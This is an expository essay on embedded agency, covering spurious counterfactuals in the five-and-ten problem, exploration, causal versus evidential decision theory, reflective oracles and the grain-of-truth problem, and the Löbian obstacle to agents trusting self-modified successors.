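The same example also shows why a shorter proof is not always more trustworthy. If the agent searches only proofs up to length *n*, the length of the misleading proof grows only with log *n*. A proof that action 1 leads to 10 must be longer than *n*, because the agent would take action 1 if it found one within the limit. Longer proofs of that sentence do exist, but only because one can run the agent, see that it takes action 2, and conclude that any statement of the form "if it takes action 1, then..." is vacuously true.

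Another repair is the *chicken rule*. If an agent finds a proof that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. The agent never has to do this as long as its formal system is consistent. If the system proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it, and the system could prove that too, which would be a contradiction. So a consistent system contains no proof that the agent avoids either bill, and no sentence about the $10 is provable merely because the agent won't take it. In the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof and the universe's code together imply that the agent does not take the $10, so under the chicken rule the spurious proof cannot exist.

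Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes an algorithm that gets this protection without an explicit rule. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, the algorithm checks whether Peano arithmetic proves that any of the possible actions leads to it. It takes the first action that passes, so it gets the best outcome it provably can. If Peano arithmetic proved that the algorithm would not take some action, it would also prove, vacuously, that the action leads to the best outcome on the list. The algorithm would then either take that action, which is a contradiction, or have already found another action that provably leads to the best outcome.

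The protection applies only when the algorithm is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein ask the same algorithm to advise a program whose options are High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but whose code always outputs Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program does not output Med, and therefore that "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3". If the algorithm considers Med before High, it recommends Med. The wiki entry describes a similar failure with the two bills. The agent reasons that it will never choose $5, so choosing $5 implies any payoff one likes, so it should choose $5.

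The algorithm has two further limits. First, it has to determine when no proof exists, which no computer can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because the algorithm is meant to define a good choice rather than to run. Second, it needs a proof that an action leads to a particular outcome, and there may be none if the world has chance events or if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

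The chicken rule also does not help the agent whose payoff depends on the consistency of arithmetic. Suppose that agent also takes action 1 whenever Peano arithmetic proves that it will not. If it took action 1 for that reason, Peano arithmetic would have proved both that the agent takes action 1 and that it doesn't, so Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent and the payoff would be 0. If the agent took action 1 for the original reason, the earlier argument would apply unchanged. Peano arithmetic therefore still proves that action 1 yields 0, and the agent still gets only 5. The chicken rule does not block this proof because it removes only proofs that depend on an action never happening.

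### Uncertainty and exploration

One possible reply is that real agents are never certain of what they will do. A program might know its own code perfectly but not whether its hardware will run the code correctly. Every action then has some positive probability, so the agent never has to divide zero by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant answer first that proofs can tolerate uncertainty. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the whole spurious argument within that 95 percent. Their second answer is that a conditional probability can be well defined without being sensible. They imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It goes right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and would also make the agent insane, with many other bad consequences. When the agent estimates the outcome conditional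 on going right, it therefore considers only the cases in which the ray struck. It gets a definite estimate of the effects of damaged circuits but learns nothing about the path on the right. If this is why it always goes left, something has gone wrong, even if the left path happens to be better.

Garrabrant found a spurious counterfactual that involves neither a proof nor a zero probability. It concerns a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm works like a betting market in which simulated traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a statement is true. A contract's price serves as the statement's probability. Traders who bet well grow richer and gain influence over prices.

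In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent that repeatedly chooses between the two bills. Each time, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff according to the market. One trader starts with most of the money and spends all of it on conditional contracts that make the $5 look better than the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The trader loses nothing on its bets about the $5, because they are accurate. Its bets about the $10 are void, because they were conditional on the agent taking the $10. The trader therefore has all its money back and does the same thing in the next round. No other trader is rich enough to move the price.

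A reader asked whether a trader with most of the wealth is representative of the difficulty. The reply was that researchers often study worst cases because the behavior of logical inductors is hard to analyze precisely, and that it is hard to tell whether such cases correspond to problems in real systems. That seems fair, since the construction shows that the definition of a logical inductor allows this behavior but doesn't show how often it would occur. Another comment pointed out that an inductor that gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved would handle the two bills correctly, since the payoff of each is easy to prove. But people want logical inductors for decisions whose payoffs are too hard to prove, and the rich trader could still cause the problem there.

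The same reader suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. This would not hurt the rich trader. Its bets about the $10 lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, and raising the price on that action doesn't make the agent take it.

Under *epsilon-exploration*, the agent ignores its estimates with a small probability ε and picks an action at random. In the five-and-ten problem, this gives the market real cases of taking the $10. The rich trader then loses its bets, and the agent learns to take the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds.

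The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from it about ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest implementing exploration with the rule that an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. This is close to the chicken rule, and Garrabrant describes the two as analogous fixes. But a consistent proof-based agent never has to act on the chicken rule, while an exploring agent has to take bad actions regularly, and in some decisions a single bad action is a disaster.

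Even free exploration would have a deeper flaw, because an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A random theft may go well for the agent, because the interviewer could not have predicted it and may see no point in punishing a one-off event. The agent would then conclude from its data that stealing is profitable. But the interviewer can recognize an agent that steals as a matter of policy, and will not hire it.

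Garrabrant builds the same flaw into the choice between the bills. Taking the $10 is still worth $5 more than taking the $5, but the agent also receives $100 if the market predicted that it would take the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would collect $105 each time. The exploring agent never finds this out, because the market can't predict when the agent will explore, and so its prediction in any given round is the same whichever bill the agent takes. Every comparison from exploration therefore favors the $10. The agent converges on taking the $10, the market comes to predict this, and the agent gets $10 instead of $105.

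Exploration thus gives the agent evidence it lacked, but about the effects of random actions rather than deliberate ones. In many environments the difference is negligible. A machine part that breaks under a random blow, for example, will also break under a deliberate one. The difference matters when something else in the environment predicts the agent, and an embedded agent can't generally rule that out.

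### Cutting the action loose

With exploration and proof search, an agent tries to find an action's consequences using its ordinary knowledge of the world. With causal decision theory, it changes its world model instead. Soares and Fallenstein describe the usual formal version, which draws on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with one node for the agent's action. The agent evaluates an action by a *causal intervention*, in which it cuts the arrows into that node, sets the node to the action, and follows the arrows out of it.

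Intervening on the action solves the five-and-ten problem. If the action is set to 10, the universe outputs 10, whatever the agent's code would have done. Intervening also handles the agent whose payoff depends on the consistency of arithmetic, because that example relied on reasoning from the action back to the proof search, and the intervention cuts this link.

Soares and Fallenstein find two faults with this method. It needs a single node for the agent's action, but an accurate description of the world contains transistors or neurons, not a node labeled "the action". People can often draw a sensible boundary around the action, but this gets harder when, for example, an agent runs on several machines at once. Whoever draws the boundary is manually supplying the separation that AIXI assumes.

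The second fault shows up when the agent faces an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Intervening on one agent's action doesn't change the other's, so the agent assumes some fixed probability *p* that its copy cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1. Defecting looks better by 1 whatever *p* is, so both copies defect and get 1 each. But the copies run the same deterministic program and cannot act differently, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each.

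Many decision theorists accept this result and hold that defecting against a perfect copy is rational. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, and add that the problem doesn't require perfect copies. An AI system might face a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its choice with 90 percent accuracy.

They would rather intervene on the output of the agent's decision algorithm, wherever that algorithm is running. Both copies' actions would then change together, and cooperation would give the better outcome. But a deterministic algorithm has only one possible output in a given situation, so supposing a different output means supposing something logically impossible. Philosophers call this a *counterpossible*. Some counterpossibles make intuitive sense. For example, one can explain how internet security would collapse if P equaled NP (roughly, if every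 problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve). That explanation would still seem right if somebody proved that P does not equal NP. In formal logic, though, a false assumption implies everything, so no consequence of it is more correct than any other.

One of their two attempts to make this precise adds a node for the algorithm to the causal diagram, with arrows to every place where the algorithm runs. Someone then has to recognize every copy of the algorithm, including copies written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. An opponent that imitates the agent 80 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise is not a copy, but it should also depend on the node. Nobody knows, either, which other mathematical facts would be different if the program had a different output. Their other attempt was the algorithm that searches for proofs, starting with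 the best outcome. It needs no diagram because the proofs trace what depends on the agent. But it gives bad advice to the program that always outputs Low, so they doubt that logical implication is the right notion. They leave open whether any satisfactory general method exists.

### Is the logical "if" to blame?

A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a post about a formal way of representing choice, argued that the five-and-ten problem has a mundane cause. Researchers wanted to use existing proof systems, so they used the "if" of formal logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals. The reader was impressed by how well this works but not surprised that it eventually fails. The reader added that almost any other design would avoid the five-and-ten problem, so avoiding it is little evidence that a design is good.

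The post's author replied that other approaches have trouble too. An agent that evaluates actions by conditional probability can be certain that it will take the $5, which leaves the value of taking the $10 undefined. Causal intervention values both bills correctly, but only by imagining something physically impossible, in which the agent's hardware leads up to one action and a different one occurs. Suppose a demon will destroy the universe if it sees a violation of physics. The demon should make no difference, because no violation will ever happen, yet one happens in each scenario that the intervention constructs. The objector conceded that the problem was broader than they had realized, but maintained that it is hard only for systems with a particular vulnerability to it.

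The objection is correct about the derivation from Löb's theorem. Step 4 depends entirely on the logical convention that an if-then sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, and nobody who says "if I had taken the $10" means that. The objector is also right that success with the two bills proves little. Causal intervention succeeds there because somebody has already marked the action on the diagram.

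But the objection does not apply to Garrabrant's trader. The market in that example uses conditional bets, which are void rather than automatically won when the condition fails, and the agent still takes the $5. The cosmic ray example involves no logical "if" either. These cases suggest that the proof-based example combines two difficulties. An agent needs a definition of what would happen if it took an action that it won't take, and it needs a way to find out that its answer is wrong.

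AIXI's prediction for an action it doesn't take is always defined, but it can stay wrong forever. This happens to an AIXI with a dogmatic prior that expects to lose all future reward if it ever deviates from its policy. Separating the agent from its environment therefore hid a problem about what action counterfactuals mean, but researchers could still study how to correct them, and did, using models that kept the agent outside its world.

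### A grain of uncertainty

Both difficulties appear in recent mathematical work on embedded agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts, as joint AIXI does. Such an agent can learn that it never takes a certain action, and conditioning on that action could then produce 0/0. The paper's definition of the best policy therefore requires a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the agent's prior must give every finite sequence of actions and percepts a probability above zero. This is easily done by including one hypothesis under which all actions and percepts are random.

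With that hypothesis in the prior, every action counterfactual has a value. But if every other hypothesis rules out an action, conditioning on that action leaves only the random hypothesis. The agent then estimates what the action would bring in a random universe, much as the agent on the left path could only picture the right path with damaged circuits.

The protection also weakens as the agent learns. An agent with a fixed policy becomes ever more certain of what it will do, and in the limit its other actions again have probability zero, so probabilities conditional on them are undefined. Meulemans and colleagues fill in these missing values with a *conditional completion*. They take a series of models that approach the final model, each containing a grain of uncertainty, and use the limit of their conditional probabilities.

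Their example is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that both cooperate. In each model of the series, both agents cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and ε shrinks toward zero. Given that one agent defects, the other is certain to defect, however small ε is. Each agent therefore concludes that defecting would bring it 1 instead of 2, and cooperates. A different series has the same limit but assigns probability ε to the case in which this agent defects and the other cooperates. Given that this agent defects, the other is now certain to cooperate, so defecting would bring 3. In the limit, both series describe two agents that always cooperate, but they imply different outcomes if one agent defects. The completion assigns a value to 0/0, and that value depends on the choice of series.

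Observation may not resolve the problem either. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any fixed, non-random policies, there are beliefs that make each policy the best available and that no observation ever contradicts. An agent that always takes the $5 can therefore be doing the best it can given its beliefs, and every prediction it gets to test can come true.

An agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead judges the future beyond that point by predicting what it will do, not by working out what would be best. An action can therefore look bad because the agent expects to follow it up badly. This tends to correct itself along the agent's usual course, because the agent keeps improving on its predicted behavior and learns to predict the improvement. But the agent can't learn this way about an action it never takes, because it never sees what it would do afterward.

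The *sensibly off-policy* condition rules this out by assumption. It concerns the gap between the best future the agent's model allows and the future the agent expects from its own behavior. After any action the agent might try, the expected gap must not be much larger than it is on the agent's actual course. The limit depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future. If a reward one step later counts for 90 percent as much, the gap can be at most about 11 percent larger. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under this and some other conditions, agents with a fixed planning depth come to act almost as well as their beliefs allow.

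Elliot Catt and colleagues, who used the condition for a related agent in 2023, conjectured that it holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, with a few exotic exceptions. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this for the Solomonoff prior. For any fixed planning depth, they construct a computable environment and a programming language for measuring simplicity such that the agent never comes to act as well as its own beliefs allow. The agent's prior gives the true process positive probability in each case, so realizability does not prevent this failure. Their construction builds on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, which also require an unlucky choice of language.

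An agent that keeps planning further ahead as it gains experience does not need the condition. It eventually performs nearly as well as its beliefs allow, because it relies less and less on predictions of its own future mistakes. Its beliefs about actions it never takes can still be wrong.

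## Self-reference in prediction and in self-trust

Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players can each predict the other perfectly, and each plays the move that beats the prediction. If the first player is going to play rock, the second plays paper. But the first foresees the paper and plays scissors instead, so the second switches to rock, and the cycle repeats. No two moves can beat each other, so two such players cannot exist. If they are programs that predict by running each other's code, neither ever moves, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

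An embedded agent shares its world with reasoners that may be modeling it, and one of them may be its own later self. This creates two different problems, both called self-reference. In the prediction problem, the agent needs accurate beliefs about others whose behavior depends on what they believe about it. In the trust problem, the agent has to decide whether to hand control to a later version of itself whose decisions it can't work out in advance. The prediction problem has a fairly complete mathematical solution for agents with unlimited computing power, but the trust problem has only partial solutions.

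### Players who learn about each other

Game theorists usually end this regress of mutual prediction by assuming that the players are in a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, this means that both players choose each move with probability one third. The assumption doesn't explain how the players would reach the equilibrium. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) see no convincing reason for a player whose strategy is private to follow any particular equilibrium. For example, a player who notices that an opponent usually plays rock might sensibly play paper.

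A Bayesian player starts with a prior over the opponent's strategies and updates it during play. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs and see every move. They proved that if each player acts optimally on their beliefs and gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use (the "grain of truth" condition), play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies.

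The condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, so everyone's prior has to include best responses to priors like their own. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

Small sets are easy to find. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that repeats forever, one such set consists of strategies that cooperate until a certain time or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The strategies differ only in that time, which may be never. Once anyone has defected, a player expects only defection and should defect too. Before that, a player should cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect first. The best response to any prior over the set is therefore also in the set.

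The grain of truth property fails if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. A defecting opponent might then be willing to return to cooperating, so cooperating once as a test can be worthwhile, but no strategy in the enlarged set does that. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call this failure typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

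AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so two AIXIs that play rock-paper-scissors cannot represent each other. Adding AIXI to the list of hypotheses doesn't help by itself, because the ideal agent for the longer list would generally be even harder to compute.

Two results suggested that no large set of strategies could work. John Nachbar's 1997 result is easiest to see in matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Nachbar required that the players learn to predict each other and that each have a nearly best response within the set. Making a simple change to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, also had to produce another strategy in the set. Every randomizing strategy in the set needed a deterministic counterpart that makes only moves the original makes with more than some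 minimum probability.

In rough outline, the argument starts from the first player's nearly best strategy and its deterministic stand-in. Because the set allows swaps, it also contains the strategy that always shows the opposite side from the stand-in, and a second player who uses this strategy beats the stand-in every time. This conflicts with the assumption that the first player has learned to predict everything in the set, since a player who can predict the other coin should win every time.

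Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001 by adding a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff, and the added amounts make the probability of an exact tie zero. So the players don't randomize. Then either they fail to predict each other, or one of them can predict a fixed sequence of moves and irrationally fails to exploit it.

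### An oracle that may randomize

By Wyeth and colleagues' count, 22 years passed before anyone found a set that was more than a toy. The new idea was the *reflective oracle*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in 2015. An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute. A question to a reflective oracle names a program *T* that can flip coins, an input *x* and a probability *p*, and asks whether *T* outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than *p*. The difficulty is that *T* may consult the same oracle. As Leike and colleagues define it for programs that output 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

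- If *T* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If *T* outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*, the oracle answers no.
- In all other cases, it may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

The last rule applies when the probability is exactly *p*. It also applies to programs that sometimes run forever without an output, where the oracle can assign the missing probability to 0 or to 1.

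Leike and colleagues show how this removes a contradiction. Let *T* be a program that asks the oracle whether *T* itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, *T* always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answers no, *T* always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes. Now let the oracle answer yes with probability *q*, so that *T* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is less than 1/2, *T* outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer yes, which would make *q* equal to 1. If *q* is more than 1/2, the oracle must always answer no, which would make *q* equal to 0. The only consistent value is *q* = 1/2, where *T* outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle is allowed to randomize.

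An agent can use the same trick to choose between two actions, *a* and *b*. It works with a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(V(a)-V(b)+1\bigr)$$

where *V* is the expected value of each action on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If *a* is better, the answer is yes, and if *b* is better, it is no. In a tie, the oracle may randomize, and either action is optimal. So in matching pennies the agent doesn't need to decide to randomize. If the oracle's answers made one player favor heads, the other player's best response would exploit it, and the first player would then have a reason to switch. With a single round and players who know each other's strategies, the only consistent answers give both sides of the coin even odds.

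Leike and colleagues take as hypotheses all environments that a coin-flipping program with a reflective oracle can produce, including every computable environment. They prove that a Bayesian mixture of these environments is also in this class, and that a program with the oracle can compute an optimal policy for each. A Bayesian agent of this kind, often called reflective AIXI, is therefore no harder to compute than its hypotheses. Its environment can contain other equally powerful agents, and its prior still has a grain of truth, meaning that it assigns the true environment a positive probability.

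No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues construct one that a program can approach step by step. At stage *k*, the program considers the first *k* questions and allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 2 to the power −*k*. It runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps and checks whether the proposed answers break the rules. If they pass, it refines them at the next stage, and if no refinement passes, it goes back and tries others. It returns to each stage only finitely many times, so each answer eventually settles, although nobody can tell when it has. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better result than anyone has for AIXI and consider the approach underappreciated.

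### What the players converge to

A grain of truth is enough for learning to predict, but not for learning to act well in an unknown game. Leike and colleagues show this with two agents that don't know they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three and would win all of them by always showing heads. The second would double its winnings by always showing tails. Neither agent tries the better strategy, because its dogmatic prior makes it expect any departure from its routine to go badly. Both priors contain a grain of truth, but no evidence ever changes what either agent does.

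Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it, explores enough to avoid this trap. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use it, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response goes to 1 in any computable game, even if the agents don't know at the start what the game is or that other agents exist. They may still be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

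The 2016 paper stated a result for Kalai and Lehrer's own case, in which ordinary Bayesian players know the game, but it did not construct the set of strategies, and it added the requirement that every player know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues construct the set, prove that the players' behavior comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, and drop that requirement. In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up showing heads about half the time, although none of them set out to randomize.

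Nachbar's result doesn't apply to their set because some of its strategies have no deterministic stand-in. One such strategy uses a list of all programs. At step *t*, it queries the oracle about what program number *t* would do and does the opposite, so every deterministic program in the list differs from it at some step. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because Wyeth and colleagues allow only computable payoffs, and because the oracle has enough influence over the players' beliefs to produce exact ties. The restriction on payoffs seems mild, since any payoff that someone could write down in full is computable.

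The assumption that all players consult the same oracle is much stronger. Different reflective oracles can give different answers to the same circular question, so players who consult different oracles might each expect an equilibrium that the others are not playing. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

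### Agents that predict themselves

The assumption is easier to accept when an agent uses the oracle to predict itself. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, *Self-AIXI*, in 2023. Unlike AIXI, it maximizes only over its next action and predicts its later actions from a model of itself, which improves as it observes what it does. Some learning programs already work partly this way. They run a computationally intensive search over future moves, train a model to imitate the result, and use the model to narrow the next search. Wyeth and colleagues think people may plan this way too, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

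Catt and colleagues' results assume that Self-AIXI's policy is one of the policies it considers possible, but they give no set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to supply such a set. They leave open whether the agent also meets the sensibly off-policy condition.

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its own policy and its environment, and its prior treats them as independent, so it learns nothing about other agents by learning about itself. Meulemans and colleagues remove this independence. Their agents' hypotheses are *universes*, each describing the agent and its environment together, including how both change as they learn. This *couples* the agent's beliefs about itself and its environment, so evidence about one can be evidence about the other. Two AI systems might be similar because they are copies of the same base model, or because they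 separately arrived at the same solution to a task. An agent that has noticed the similarity can predict the other partly by examining itself.

The twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent reasoning by causal intervention defects against an exact copy of itself, shows how this changes behavior. The payoffs are again 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects. Suppose the agent believes that the twin will make the same choice with probability *s*. It expects 2*s* if it cooperates and *s* + 3(1 − *s*), or 3 − 2*s*, if it defects. Cooperating is better whenever *s* is above 3/4, and for an exact copy *s* is 1. The other player doesn't have to be a copy, and unlike agents in much earlier work on cooperation between similar programs, the agent doesn't have to read anyone's code.

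This is evidential decision theory, and a causal decision theorist will object that choosing to cooperate doesn't make the twin cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues reply that similarities between agents are a real feature of the world and that a good predictor should use them. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior always includes some coupling. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because most of the program for the first can be reused for the second, so the prior gives it more weight. This explains why an agent with such a prior would expect similarity before seeing any evidence of it, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should act on a correlation that its action doesn't cause.

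Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about how its behavior correlates with that of others. An *embedded equilibrium* is the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium and accounts for the actual similarities between agents. They prove that their agents with a grain of truth converge to the subjective kind, up to a small ε. This guarantees little about behavior, since even an agent that always takes the $5 bill can be playing a best response given its beliefs.

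Meulemans and colleagues assume that embedded Bayesian agents in general have a grain of truth, and work out what follows. They prove it only for the agents in their framework, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (MUPI). These agents start with a prior that covers all computable universes, favors simple ones, and uses reflective oracles to include the agents themselves.

Both groups therefore use the same device to solve mutual prediction, but their agents can behave differently. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, but two MUPI agents that recognize each other as similar can cooperate. Accurate beliefs about the other player do not determine how an agent should evaluate its own options.

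### Approving a successor by proof

The maxima in AIXI's equation guarantee by definition that its later selves will choose well. An agent that regards its later selves as part of the world needs some other reason to expect good choices from them. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem using agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, an agent builds a successor only after proving that doing so will achieve its goal.

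Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a version in which the difficulty is easy to locate. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component, the suggester, that it doesn't fully trust. The suggester proposes an action with a proof, in a fixed formal system such as standard set theory, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the fallback. Anyone who believes that the theorems of set theory are true can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback.

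Suppose that such an agent runs a dam and is considering a new version of itself with the same design. The new version will open a gate only after proving that opening it is at least as good as leaving it shut. The present agent can prove this about the new version by reading its code. But it also has to infer "opening the gate will be good" from "the new version will have a proof that opening the gate is good", and to make the same inference for every statement the new version might prove. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can make this inference only for statements that it can already prove. If the agent makes it for all statements, its system proves everything, including false statements. If it doesn't, it can't approve the new version. This dilemma is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

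An agent with a finished proof in hand can check the steps itself and accept the conclusion. The problem arises when it must trust proofs it hasn't seen. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes accepting one judgment of a second agent from affirming in advance every judgment it might make. A successor needs this advance approval, because there would be little point in building a smarter agent if the present one could already work out all of its decisions.

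The obstacle also applies to the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine must prove that switching is better than carrying on as it is. But it can't prove that its own formal system is consistent, so it can't rule out finding a contradiction if it carries on. It could prove anything from a contradiction, and might then happen to approve the best possible policy. It therefore can't prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on.

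*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to relying on proof because an agent needs a prior over environments before it can prove anything about them, and the choice of prior is arbitrary. It concludes that the agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Fallenstein and Soares largely accept this for the physical world, but answer that a successor's source code is a mathematical object, and that proof is the natural tool for an agent that wants to be very sure of some property of it. They also expect similar problems without proofs, and give an example.

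### The button that nobody presses

In the example, an agent wants a button to get pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same situation at the next step. It reasons, "If I don't press it now, then at the next step I'll either press it or have found a good argument that it will get pressed even if I don't. Either way it gets pressed, so I can leave it for now." The agent does nothing, and since every later step is the same, it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

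An agent can reason this way only if it fully trusts its later self's arguments. If it has an axiom that whatever its later self proves is true, it can turn this reasoning into a formal proof. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't complete the proof, so it presses the button instead. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that set theory avoids the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. An agent needs enough trust to approve harmless rewrites, but not so much that it approves a plan in which nobody ever does the work.

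The paradox depends on an endless future and an agent indifferent to delay. With a deadline, the agent at the last step would have nobody to leave the job to, and an agent that values early success would lose something by waiting. But a person can see that somebody has to press the button even without a deadline, so the formal agent still lacks some ordinary good sense. The paradox does not need formal proof either. Fallenstein found nearly the same paradox in a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed to get around the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities.

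### Weaker kinds of trust

The most cautious approach is to let the successor reason but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes reducing the second agent to a theorem-proving assistant, whose results the first agent accepts one at a time. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean that it cannot change some parts of its code. This approach requires the original agent to stay in charge, so it does not cover successors that replace their makers.

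Another answer is to have each successor use a weaker formal system than its maker. If *T*₀ is set theory, then *T*₁ is *T*₀ with an added axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ adds the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, which can approve one that uses *T*₅. Each approval is sound, assuming a somewhat stronger axiom than those of set theory, but after seven rewrites the agents reach *T*₀ and have to stop. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this satisfactory.

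They prefer an infinite sequence of systems that Fallenstein constructed in 2013. Each system can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only for theorems which state that something holds at every time and which a computer can check for any given time. "The AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*, for every *t*" qualifies if the environment is computable. "The button eventually gets pressed", the kind of statement the procrastinating agent relied on, doesn't qualify because it says that something happens at some time. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximize a discounted sum of rewards, provided that the rewards and discounts are computable fractions.

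Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, works with belief instead of proof. Standard logics of belief include *positive introspection*, the rule that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach shows that this rule leads to inconsistency once the agent can think about sentences that refer to themselves. Suppose the agent never believes a contradiction. Then the sentence "if I believe this contradiction, it is true" holds automatically, because its first half is false. The agent believes whatever its logic proves, so it believes that sentence. Positive introspection makes Löb's theorem apply to belief, so the agent also believes the contradiction.

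Ahrenbach's *Löb-safe* logics replace positive introspection with a milder requirement, that an agent believes something only if it considers it possible that it knows it. This assumes an agent can believe something without believing that it does, which seems true of people. But the logics cover only one agent's beliefs, and Ahrenbach derives no result about approving successors. They also don't help an agent that acts on formal proofs. Whenever set theory proves a statement, it also proves that the statement has a proof, and we can't remove that feature the way we can drop an axiom about belief.

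Löb's theorem can even be useful in such settings. Ahrenbach mentions Andrew Critch's work on programs that read each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Each program needs to prove only one fact about the other, whereas an agent that approves a successor needs to trust the successor's reasoning in general.

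### Trust without proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that agents who reason this way would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems showing that they would under certain conditions. The paper defines an agent as trusting a later agent if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later agent.

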